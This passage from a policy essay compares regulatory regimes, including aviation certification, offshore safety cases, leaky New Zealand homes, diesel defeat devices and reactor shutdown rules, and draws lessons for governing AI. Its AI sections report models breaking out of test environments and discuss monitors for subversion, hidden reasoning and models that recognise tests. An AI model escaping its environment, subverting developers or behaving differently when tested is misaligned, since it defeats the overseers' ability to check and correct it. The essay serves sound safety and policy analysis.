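The choice of method played a modest role in the FAA's forecast of costs and benefits. The agency expected costs of $3.9 million and benefits of $27.8 million. Of those benefits, $9.9 million would come from savings in certification and $17.9 million from greater safety, which the FAA attributed to tighter requirements on stalls and icing.

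The most unusual aircraft are now largely assessed outside Part 23. One company with an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft told GAO that the new Part 23 had let it seek approval sooner, and that it would otherwise have applied in another country first. In 2022, however, the FAA decided to treat such aircraft as a special class. It now writes criteria for each design, borrowing partly from Part 23. The FAA states in its current list of ASTM standards that these standards are for traditional aeroplanes and that a novel design needs a separate evaluation.

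Neither the FAA nor GAO appears to have published how many applicants departed from ASTM's standards. FAA staff said in 2020 that more innovative projects were proposing their own means of compliance. But such proposals sometimes consisted of ASTM standards that the FAA had not yet accepted, so an increase in them does not show that applicants were using different methods.

If nearly everyone uses ASTM's standards, Abbott was right about the practice, though the FAA is right about the law. The standards still might not be holding back better methods, since the maker of a conventional aeroplane may have no reason to depart from a standard that its own industry wrote. The FAA could investigate this by comparing approval times for the three sources and asking applicants whether a difference in those times had led them to drop a design.

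Aircraft software shows how one accepted method can become the only one. GAMA, the manufacturers' association for small aircraft, has asked the FAA to remove from one of its orders a requirement to use only DO-178, an industry standard for developing and checking such software. GAMA wants the FAA to recognise DO-178 as one means of compliance among others. The association represents firms that want cheaper approval, but if it reads the order correctly, the FAA has instructed its staff to accept fewer methods than its policy allows.

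### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Part 23 gives applicants a list of goals, each with its own means of compliance, while the British offshore regime requires a single argument about the whole installation. The British regime followed the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, which killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump. The platform's work permit system should have warned the night shift, but they did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded.

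Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. He also criticised regulations that imposed solutions instead of objectives, because they fell behind technology, discouraged sound innovation and could lead operators to put compliance ahead of safety. He found that official guidance had also discouraged alternatives, even though it was not binding. This is relevant to AI, where voluntary codes contain much of the detail.

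The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required every operator to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had taken over offshore safety from the energy department. Existing platforms could not legally operate after November 1995 without an accepted safety case.

A safety case describes the platform and how the operator manages it. It identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and explains the measures taken against it. The operator must show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, that is, until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. It must also show that workers could survive in a refuge long enough to escape. To deal with a possible gas explosion, one operator might build a blast wall, another might keep less gas on the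 platform, and a third might move the living quarters to a separate structure.

HSE's specialists read the case, question its assumptions and ask for more evidence. If they accept it, inspectors visit the platform to see whether the equipment and the crew's habits match the document. Under a requirement added in 1996, independent engineers must also check the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. The operator remains responsible for safety after the case is accepted, and must revise the case when the platform changes.

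Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale. This is weak evidence for safety cases, because such disasters are rare under any rules. Even if the old regime would have led to one every 25 years on average, there would be about a 22% chance of none in the 38 years since 1988. Oil and gas leaks are frequent enough to track, and they roughly halved between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, according to HSE's records.

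But much else changed in those years. In 1989, before Cullen reported, the government introduced a prescriptive rule requiring operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to the pipelines serving their platforms. The industry had a new regulator and a vivid memory of the fire. Production fell, newer installations needed fewer people, and the rules on reporting leaks changed. Every operator had to write a safety case at about the same time, so there was no comparable group of British platforms without one. The record is consistent with safety cases having helped, but it cannot separate their effect from that of the valves or the new regulator.

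### A safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. For decades, the aircraft's layout had allowed fuel to reach a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger.

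The people who prepared the case assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave called the result a paperwork exercise. He recommended short cases, written as far as possible by the people who run the equipment, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger instead of reassurance.

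The Nimrod used familiar technology, and its long service made the reviewers careless. A regulator that reserves its closest scrutiny for unfamiliar methods could make the same mistake. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models encourages AI developers to argue that a model is safe because its training resembles that of earlier models. When a developer argues this, examiners should check how carefully anyone assessed the earlier models.

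### A licensing route for any kind of reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried to open its licensing to different technologies through a set of rules called Part 53. Its older rules were written for water-cooled reactors. One of them limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 °F, which is irrelevant to a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, so its designer needs exemptions. Part 53 instead limits radiation doses and requires an analysis of overall risk, and each designer proposes equipment and safety functions to meet those requirements. This gives designers more freedom than the separate nuclear rules that require diverse equipment. Congress asked for the new framework in 2019, with a deadline of the end of 2027, and the commission published its proposed text in October 2024. Applicants can still choose the older routes. No reactor operates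 under Part 53 yet, so there is no evidence on whether it will be quicker for unusual designs or will repeat the FAA's early delays.

### Safety cases for AI

A developer can build a safety case on whatever method it uses, so the idea appeals to people who do not want to prescribe a technique for AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy despite having the ability. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Capability tests mainly support the argument from inability, so a regulator that accepted only these tests would exclude most of these options.

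Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case applies to a given context. This matters for AI because a model that is safe in a sealed research environment may be dangerous with internet access.

OpenAI adopted the idea after its models broke out of their test environments. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

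The guidelines that accompany this statement are more specific than a pure safety-case regime would need. They cover the training of a model but not its later use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Some describe results, such as a monitoring system that catches a high proportion of misaligned actions. Others name techniques, such as hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it and keeping records in storage that nobody can overwrite. OpenAI expects the list to change. If other companies or officials adopted the list as a template, a developer that trained its models differently would have to explain why parts of it did not apply.

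The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI plans to test each safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The dissent is a good remedy for the failure in the Nimrod safety case, where the independent adviser did not challenge the people who wrote it. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, while an offshore operator has to convince a public regulator.

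In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that, like the company frameworks, they depend on listing risks in advance. Offshore operators must also list their hazards, but they have decades of leaks, fires and explosions to learn from.

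By November OpenAI had gone further, reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work will complement its safety cases. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

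One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

If the fourth claim is false, a lack of observed attempts is weak evidence for the third, because staff might have missed them. The fourth also depends on a particular method, since it assumes that subversion involves reasoning that somebody can inspect. A developer that monitors its model's actions instead could not support that claim, but it might support the broader claim that it would catch any attempt before it caused harm. A regulator could require the broader claim and accept detectable reasoning as one way to comply.

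The same choice arises in a later proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level, under common standards that cover different technical approaches. For the first level, however, OpenAI would concentrate on how well people can monitor the model. If that means readable reasoning, the standard will favour one technical approach from the start.

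The first of thezvi's two posts reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. ASTM's committee offers a partial model, because regulators from several countries take part in it and the FAA can change or refuse the committee's standards. Without a regulator in that position, the three companies would decide which methods count as normal for themselves and their competitors.

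### Judging an unfamiliar argument

FAA officials who doubted a new proposal could compare it with the old Part 23, whose level of safety the public had accepted. Regulators of advanced AI have no such baseline. Unless they first decide how much risk is acceptable, they will end up judging a new method by how closely it resembles the usual one.

Examiners also need to know how often a faulty method would pass the developer's tests. Suppose an examiner thinks there is an 80% chance that a new alignment method works, and that a working method would pass a test 95% of the time. If a faulty method would pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the examiner's confidence to about 99%. If a faulty method would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it only to 86%. Examiners can estimate this rate for a familiar method because they have seen failures. For a new method, they could ask the developer to build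 faulty versions and see whether the test catches them, though this has the same weakness as tests with planted misbehaviour.

Examiners also need to understand what the method assumes. An offshore inspector who reads about a blast wall knows to ask how strong an explosion it can withstand. For a new way of training a model, the equivalent question might be whether the effect survives further training, or whether the model behaves as well when it does not suspect it is being tested. An examiner who has never worked with the method may not know which question to ask. The developer knows the method best but has a stake in the answer, so the regulator needs its own researchers, or outside researchers with enough access to repeat the experiments.

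Finally, the regulator has to know what would happen if the argument were wrong. It can accept a less certain argument for a model in a sealed environment, where other safeguards would contain a failure, than for one that millions of people use. It could therefore approve a new method for limited use and widen the approval as evidence builds up, as long as it can withdraw the model if the method fails. That condition excludes models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

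Each of these judgements takes skilled staff, and the first developer to use a method has to wait while those staff learn it. Regulators can make the second application easier by sharing what they accepted, as European aviation authorities do, but the FAA treats an applicant's own means of compliance as proprietary. Some FAA staff worry that companies that later modify or repair an aeroplane will struggle to find out how the original designer met the rules. The same problem arises when one company adapts another's AI model. If the safety argument is secret, the second company may remove something the argument depended on.

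## Leaky buildings and diesel cars: performance-based rules that failed

The FAA and Britain's offshore inspectors examine a firm's method before anyone relies on it. In the early 1990s New Zealand also let builders choose their own methods, but without examining those methods as carefully, and tens of thousands of homes became damp and began to rot. American regulators did test diesel engines before sale, but manufacturers knew exactly what the laboratory test would involve, and some designed their engines to run differently on the road.

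### A building code that set results

Until the 1990s, local councils in New Zealand told builders how to build. Their by-laws differed from place to place, and 19 government departments administered further rules. The Building Act 1991 replaced this system with a national code that set the results buildings had to achieve. The code came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency, and that Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes around the same time.

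Under the code, roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. The structure had to last 50 years and the cladding (the outer skin of the walls) 15 years, according to Easton's *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (2010).

*Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) describes the two ways to comply with the building code. A builder could follow an "acceptable solution", a published method that every council had to accept. Anything else was an "alternative solution", which a builder could use if the council or a private certifier was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it met the code.

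A contributor to the trade magazine Building Today recalls that the recipe for outside walls gave only nominal coverage to three types of cladding, because the drafters expected architects to design their own alternatives. Officials had little to judge those alternatives by, since the official guidance on testing whether a home would keep water out had nine lines on windows, doors and cladding, most of which referred to a single test standard.

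### An easy route for one kind of alternative

Designers told Hunn and colleagues that councils were generally reluctant to approve alternative solutions. Cladding was an exception, and Hunn and colleagues concluded that approval for it had become too easy.

The Act had provided a stricter route to approval. The Building Industry Authority (BIA), the national regulator, could accredit a new product after an independent appraisal, and councils then had to accept it. By 2002 the BIA had accredited 11 products, none of them a cladding. Suppliers found accreditation slow and expensive, and they could instead get an appraisal certificate from BRANZ, the building industry's research association. Councils usually treated the certificate as reasonable grounds for approval. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific test of whether rain could get through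 them.

Checks during construction were also weak. The law did not require inspections, and some councils favoured letting trusted builders inspect their own work. Councils competed with private certifiers for fees, and some judged staff by how quickly they issued consents.

The code was equally open to every method, but a certificate made new claddings much easier to approve than most other departures from the recipe. This probably steered innovation towards cladding, although nobody appears to have measured the effect.

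### How the houses rotted

From the mid-1990s, many buyers in the larger cities wanted Mediterranean-style houses with smooth plastered walls, balconies and no eaves. Builders covered the timber frames with monolithic cladding, a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often without a cavity behind it to drain water. In 1995 a change to the national timber treatment standard allowed them to use untreated pine for the frames.

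New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drives the rain into cracks and joints. Water entered around windows and balcony rails, got trapped behind the cladding and soaked the timber. Hunn and colleagues saw houses where large parts of the frame had rotted within two years of construction.

Older houses leaked too, but eaves kept rain off the walls, water that got in could often drain or dry out, and treated timber resisted decay. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, point out that the industry gave up these defences gradually, through separate decisions made for different reasons.

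Some invented figures show how the risk could grow unnoticed. Suppose water gets past the cladding in 30% of traditional houses, stays in the wall in 10% of those, and then rots 20% of the frames it soaks. A traditional house then has a 0.6% chance of rotting. If a builder removes the drainage cavity and any water that gets in always stays, the chance rises to 6%. If the builder keeps the cavity but uses timber that always rots when soaked, the chance is 3%. With both changes, it is 30%. Someone who tested each change on an otherwise traditional house would badly underestimate the risk of combining them.

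According to people interviewed by Hunn and colleagues, a weakness of BRANZ's appraisals was that they often covered a single product and not the whole wall. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dropping one safeguard because a second remains, then later dropping the second without checking what now depends on it.

### The number of homes and the cost

Early estimates of repair costs were far too low. In 2002 Hunn and colleagues assumed an average repair cost of $20,000 and suggested that repairs to apartments built over the previous decade might cost NZ$120–240 million. They noted that some people would consider even this excessive.

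In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) estimated for the government that 42,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 had failed or would fail, at a total cost of $11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. Layton gives PwC's full range as 22,000 to 89,000 homes. The middle estimate is roughly a tenth of the homes built in that period, with an average cost of about $270,000 per failed home.

The highest figure came from an expert panel that included representatives of homeowners and building surveyors. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that the panel expected at least 80% of homes with monolithic cladding to fail within 15 years and put the total cost at almost $23 billion. Officials thought the panel had probably overstated the problem.

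Layton asks whether the reform could have been worthwhile despite these costs. He converts PwC's figure to 1991 prices, discounts future repairs at 8% a year, and removes taxes and the failures he assumes would have happened under the old rules. After a few further adjustments, he estimates the cost at about $1.4 billion. New Zealand put up buildings worth $77 billion between 1993 and 2005, so Layton calculates that the reform would have covered this cost if it had made construction about 1.8% more productive.

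This calculation discounts the repairs but not the buildings. Discounting both raises the required productivity gain to more than 3%, even without counting damage to people's health. A gain of that size is possible, but Layton has no measurement of how much the new code improved productivity. His figures show only that the reform could have done more good than harm despite the costly failure.

### Different materials with the same weakness

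Freedom of method did produce some variety, as builders could choose from many new claddings, some of them imported. Hunn and colleagues report that fibre cement, polystyrene, stucco and plywood systems together covered about 41% of new homes, and perhaps as many as 80% of modern multi-unit ones. However, many of these walls depended on a perfect outer seal and had no reliable way to get rid of water that got past it, so walls made from different products could fail in the same way.

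Builders converged on this kind of wall because they faced similar incentives, although the code did not require it. Land was expensive, and planning rules on how close a house could be to its boundary rewarded designs without eaves, which left more room for living space. The style was fashionable and the claddings were cheap. Developers could also sell a home before the buyer had a chance to notice the rot.

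The convergence was only partial, because large housing companies that built standard designs with familiar details generally avoided the problem. This limited the damage to the country's housing stock, but it did not help families who had spent their savings on apartments that rotted.

So many houses failed at around the same time that they also overwhelmed the system for putting faults right. Builders and councils can pay for a few bad houses a year, but not for tens of thousands. Easton notes that investigators often explain an accident as several weaknesses that happened to line up, like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. He argues that coincidence cannot explain thousands of similar failures. The same weaknesses kept lining up because builders copied the same combination.

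Limiting how quickly a new method spreads can reduce this danger. New Zealand issued consents for about 22,500 homes a year. If 40% of new homes use one method and its faults take five years to appear, builders will have used it in 45,000 homes before anyone knows about them. Zuccollo and Hensen discuss an alternative in which the regulator first allows 1,000 houses of a new design and monitors them. They think this would not work for housing, because the trials would take too long and several innovations would overlap. Such trials would suit products whose faults appear within months.

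### Missing accountability

The code made owners depend on other people's judgement but gave them little redress if that judgement was wrong. A large building site could have more than 50 subcontractors, as well as a developer, a designer, a project manager and an inspector, and each could blame the others. Hunn and colleagues found that some developers wound up their companies as soon as a project finished, which left buyers with nobody to sue.

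The Act also barred most claims after ten years, although cladding had to last 15 years and the structure 50. For much of a building's required life, its owner had no practical way to enforce the durability requirement. In 1987, the government had closed a corporation that guaranteed new houses. The commission that designed the new system recommended a similar body, but Easton says legislators left it out.

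Peter May, a political scientist, analysed the leaky buildings in 2003. Layton quotes his view that the problems would still have arisen under the old rules but "very likely would have been identified and addressed before becoming a crisis". May (2007) later compared building, fire, food and nuclear safety in *Regulatory regimes and accountability* and found that rules focused on systems or results can leave gaps in accountability. These gaps can undermine the rules and allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

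Similar walls leaked in Canada and the United States under different rules, which supports the first half of May's judgement. Vancouver suspended most construction with polystyrene systems in January 1996, and North Carolina required drainage inside them from 1997. New Zealand could therefore have learned of the danger years before its own crisis became public. The BIA's chairman later apologised to the responsible minister for not telling him about the leaks before April 2002, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*. The second half is harder to test, because nobody can observe how quickly New Zealand's old councils would have reacted.

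Councils ended up paying much of the bill because New Zealand courts can make one negligent party cover the shares of others that cannot pay. When builders had disappeared, councils could still raise the money through local taxes. Under later legislation, central government and the local council would together pay half the cost of approved repairs if the owner gave up the right to sue either of them.

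### A partial return to prescription

Hunn and colleagues called the 1991 Act "fundamentally sound" and found that almost nobody in the industry wanted to return to the old rules. The BIA had appointed them, but they criticised it freely and wanted it to do more. They recommended more prescriptive acceptable solutions for moisture and durability, and clearer procedures for approving alternatives.

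The Building Act 2004 and the rules that followed went in this direction. Councils now needed accreditation before they could approve building work. Private certifiers could also apply, but Layton found none registered several years later. Officials required treated timber for most framing and rewrote the acceptable solution for outside walls. That solution now scores a wall's risk by features such as its height, eaves and exposure to wind, and requires a drained cavity behind many claddings when the score is high.

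The code remains performance-based because builders can still propose alternatives. The new recipe is more detailed, but it mainly adds a second defence against water, and it still allows several kinds of outer skin. It therefore addresses the shared weakness without making every builder go back to the same traditional wall.

A 2009 government review concluded that the new system was more expensive than necessary and gave firms no incentive to improve productivity. Zuccollo and Hensen add that stricter rules could discourage investment in innovation. The changes also didn't end the leaks. BRANZ's *Weathertightness* cites several recent studies that found problems in houses less than ten years old, which people in the industry blame partly on how the industry operates.

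### Cars that recognised the laboratory

New Zealand's building officials had too few criteria to test a wall against. Regulators of diesel cars had a numerical emissions limit and a precise test, but the test was so predictable that a car's computer could detect it.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Manufacturers can remove these gases with a fluid containing urea or capture them in a trap. AEI, an American think tank, explains that clearing the trap burns extra fuel, which reduces fuel economy and performance. A manufacturer could therefore make a car more attractive to buyers by running its emissions controls fully only during emissions tests.

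In the American laboratory test, a technician drives the car on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. If the readings matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. It reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

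Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars in California with portable instruments. After an official investigation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to detect the tests. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Investigators could find the written instructions for recognising a test, which an AI model that recognises tests does not have. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the American judgment against the company at $14.7 billion.

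### The earlier case of truck engines

The EPA had faced almost the same problem with heavy trucks in the 1990s. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes a laboratory test that averaged emissions measured at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make them more responsive, and emissions rose.

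Averaging can hide high emissions even without such software. Suppose an engine emits 4 units in each of 12 test conditions and 16 units in a thirteenth, which resembles steady motorway driving. The average is 4.9, so the engine meets a limit of 5. But a truck driven mostly on motorways will emit about three times the limit.

EPA sued the leading engine manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay an $83 million penalty in what was then the agency's largest enforcement settlement. EPA said about 1.3 million engines were involved, so the penalty was only about $64 per engine. The manufacturers also agreed to spend much more on cleaner engines and other projects. Their defenders replied that EPA had approved the electronic controls and that the engines met the standard on EPA's own test. This is a serious argument if the legal requirement is a test result. EPA answered that the law also banned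 "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving.

Companies can exploit a test without illegal software. In 2016 the British government tested diesel cars from many manufacturers and found no device like Volkswagen's in other companies' cars. But outside the laboratory, the newest models emitted about six times the European limit on average. The manufacturers used different engines and emission controls, but all of them designed their cars to pass the same test, and the controls worked poorly in conditions the test did not cover.

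### Testing on the road

After the truck case, EPA set limits that engines had to meet across a wide range of ordinary driving conditions, and later required manufacturers to test trucks in use, but it continued to rely mainly on laboratory tests for cars. Within days of Volkswagen's admission, EPA told carmakers that it might also test cars using any driving pattern they could reasonably encounter in normal use. Because officials have not described these tests in advance, engineers cannot easily program a car to recognise them.

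Since 2017 the European Union has required new diesel models to pass a road test with portable instruments. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, to allow for measurement error and variation between journeys. Even so, that limit of 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre was only about a third of what the newest cars in the British tests had emitted. A less exact measurement in realistic conditions can control pollution better than a precise one in a laboratory.

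Road tests have their own weaknesses. European rules specify the kinds of route and weather that count, so manufacturers can still prepare for those conditions. Instruments attached to the exhaust add weight and might help software detect the test. Officials can avoid both problems by measuring customers' cars without warning, but then they have to test enough cars of each model to distinguish a deceptive design from a badly maintained engine.

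### Whether the rules or their enforcement failed

The two cases lacked different conditions for a performance-based rule, and they also differed in whether the responsible firm could pay for the damage.

| What the rule needed | New Zealand homes | Diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement that officials could check | Largely missing: "undue dampness" had no number | Present: a limit on emissions |
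| A reliable measurement before sale | Missing: faults took years to appear | Misleading: the laboratory did not represent the road |
| Monitoring in use | Very weak | Weak before 2015 |
| A firm that could pay for failure | Often missing | Present |

Defenders of performance-based rules say that enforcement failed in both cases. When the Hunn report appeared, the New Zealand minister George Hawkins said that investigators had not found a leak in any building that complied with the code, according to Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister*. He concluded that the difficulty was determining when buildings complied. The contributor to Building Today goes further, saying that no leaky building met the code.

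The second claim is true almost by definition. The code required walls to keep out damaging water, so a wall that let it in broke the code. Officials needed a way to identify such a wall before anyone bought the house, and the code gave them little help. Hawkins identified the difficulty correctly, but it is a weakness of the rule as well as of its enforcement.

Prescriptive rules would not have removed every cause of the leaks. Easton points to poor supervision and a decline in apprenticeships. The 1995 timber standard, which was prescriptive because it listed permitted materials, also contributed by allowing a weaker material. Hunn and colleagues thought the industry blamed inspectors too readily for failures that involved everyone from designers to product manufacturers.

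The defenders also have a good argument about Volkswagen. Its software was already illegal, and a company willing to deceive a regulator could do so under a prescriptive rule as well. If the law had required a particular trap, Volkswagen could have installed it and used software to run it less often.

But the form of a rule affects how much enforcement costs. Under the old by-laws, an inspector with a builder's experience could check whether a wall had the required materials and details. Under the new code, the same inspector had to predict how an unfamiliar wall would perform for 15 years. Hunn and colleagues thought councils could not reasonably employ experts in every alternative building method, and many councils were trying to reduce their costs. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese argues that governments need to anticipate such problems and compare them with the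 problems of other kinds of rules.

The enforcement argument is stronger for diesel engines than for New Zealand's homes. EPA could keep its emissions limit and measure emissions under more realistic conditions. New Zealand's inspectors would have caught missing seals and careless work if they had visited more often, but they still would not have known whether a new kind of wall could survive years of rain. They needed tests of complete walls to find that out, and until those tests existed, more detailed construction rules were the safer choice.

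## Rules that require different methods: reactor shutdown and post-quantum cryptography

A performance-based rule judges each product on its own. An inspector who approves a wall because it keeps water out has no reason to ask whether a thousand other walls depend on the same seal. Such a rule permits diversity but makes nobody responsible for providing it. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required reactor owners to install backup equipment that differs from the main shutdown system. NIST, the US standards institute, looked for encryption methods based on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery would not break them all.

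### Two breakers with the same fault

Engineers call the rapid shutdown of a reactor a scram. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, electrically powered mechanisms held the control rods out of the core, and their current passed through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the mechanisms lost power and the rods dropped into the core, according to an NRC analysis.

On 22 February 1983 the protection system at Salem's first reactor sent the signal to shut down, but neither breaker opened, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. The control room's instruments and computer data showed that the breakers had failed, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, the staff did not realise this and restarted the reactor. Three days later both breakers failed again. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* calls this the first time a US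 commercial plant had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage, but the NRC fined the owners $850,000, then its largest fine.

NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the breaker failures to improper maintenance, which had worn out the undervoltage relays, the parts that open a breaker when they lose power. The second breaker was a backup for the first, but it had the same type of relay and the same maintenance. Even a small shared cause makes a joint failure far more likely, as in the earlier calculation for five AI developers. The industry had given the NRC various estimates of the risk of a failed shutdown over the years. After Salem, the NRC acknowledged that these estimates were very uncertain.

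The NRC required the automatic signal in Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors to operate a second release on each breaker. This release opens the breaker when it receives power, whereas the first does so when it loses power. Reactor owners also had to test equipment after maintenance and analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting. These two measures matter because careless maintenance can disable two different devices as easily as two identical ones.

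### The 1984 rule

The regulator had worried about failed shutdowns since the mid-1960s. Lochbaum's *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (2018) describes the 1970s as a long exchange of studies and counter-studies between the regulator and a resisting industry. The NRC adopted a rule in June 1984, the year after Salem. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, covers the two main types of water-cooled reactor.

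| Reactor | What it must have | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every pressurised-water reactor | Equipment that starts the backup water supply and stops the turbine | Diverse from the main shutdown system and independent of it |
| Those made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | A second scram system as well | Diverse and independent |
| Every boiling-water reactor | Another way to trigger insertion of the rods | Diverse and independent |
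| | A system that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons | At least equivalent to a stated dose |
| | Automatic shutdown of the pumps that circulate water through the core | Reliable |

The rule prescribes which functions need a backup and which part of the backup must differ from the main system, generally everything from the sensor's output to the last device in the chain. It leaves the choice of equipment largely open. For example, the owner may vary the flow, concentration and type of boron, as long as the effect matches that of 86 gallons a minute of a standard solution in a vessel of standard size. A regulator can therefore require a different method and still judge it by its result.

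The rule did not require a second scram system at Salem, the plant that prompted much of the concern, because Westinghouse had made its reactor. The requirements vary by manufacturer because the NRC followed the structure of a petition from a group of utilities. According to an NRC staff paper, most of the prescribed changes came from that petition, although the most common comment on the proposal was that no rule was necessary. The companies that had to pay for the equipment therefore had considerable influence on where the rule required diversity.

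### How different is different enough?

The rule does not define "diverse", which led to a years-long dispute. According to an NRC paper on the dispute, guidance published with the rule called for different equipment "to the extent reasonable and practicable". Some boiling-water reactors used the same type of trip unit, the device that compares a sensor's reading with a limit, in both shutdown systems. The NRC's staff wanted different trip units, but opponents argued that the change would be expensive and add almost no safety.

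*CRGR Review of Backfitting Appeals* (Taylor, 1989) records a formal appeal by the reactors' owners against what they called "total equipment diversity". The NRC's executive director upheld the staff's position in September 1990. More than six years after adopting the rule, the NRC asked the owner of one plant to confirm that it complied (*Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements*, 1991). A regulator that asked AI developers for "different" safeguards would face the same argument over whether two filters built on one underlying model count as different.

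### Identical copies of software

Computers made the problem harder because a plant's redundant control channels may all run the same program and so contain the same mistakes. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the officials who review digital controls, states that engineers can fully test only fairly simple systems. It calls correlated failure "common-cause failure."

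The NRC has become more flexible about how plants address common-cause failures. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let plants use risk estimates to justify their level of diversity, even if that meant having no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with edits. The resulting policy, which Veil (2023) sets out in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, requires applicants to look for common-cause failures and show that each one is reasonably prevented, limited in its effects or not significant to risk. They must provide a diverse backup if a failure is significant and they cannot show that other measures are adequate.

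A plant can therefore make its case without diverse equipment in several ways:

- It can test the system exhaustively, covering every sequence of inputs and every path through the program.
- It can use another protective measure, such as a timer that moves equipment to a safe position if the software stops responding.
- It can show that the consequences would be tolerable. For events that engineers expect during a plant's life, the release of radiation must stay within 10% of the applicable dose guideline.
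- It can show that the failure adds little to the plant's overall risk, while keeping adequate safety margins and several layers of defence.

Exhaustive testing is rarely possible. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million input combinations, but about 10¹⁸ sequences of three combinations. Testing all of those sequences at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. An AI model that accepts any text has vastly more possible inputs, so its developer could not use this exemption.

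If a plant relies on diversity, the NRC asks for different products that can each do the job alone. They may not share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could disable the safety function. They also may not share engineering or maintenance tools that could introduce the same fault into both. The NRC mentions a method of scoring a system's diversity, but tells reviewers not to rely on it alone because nobody has benchmarked it.

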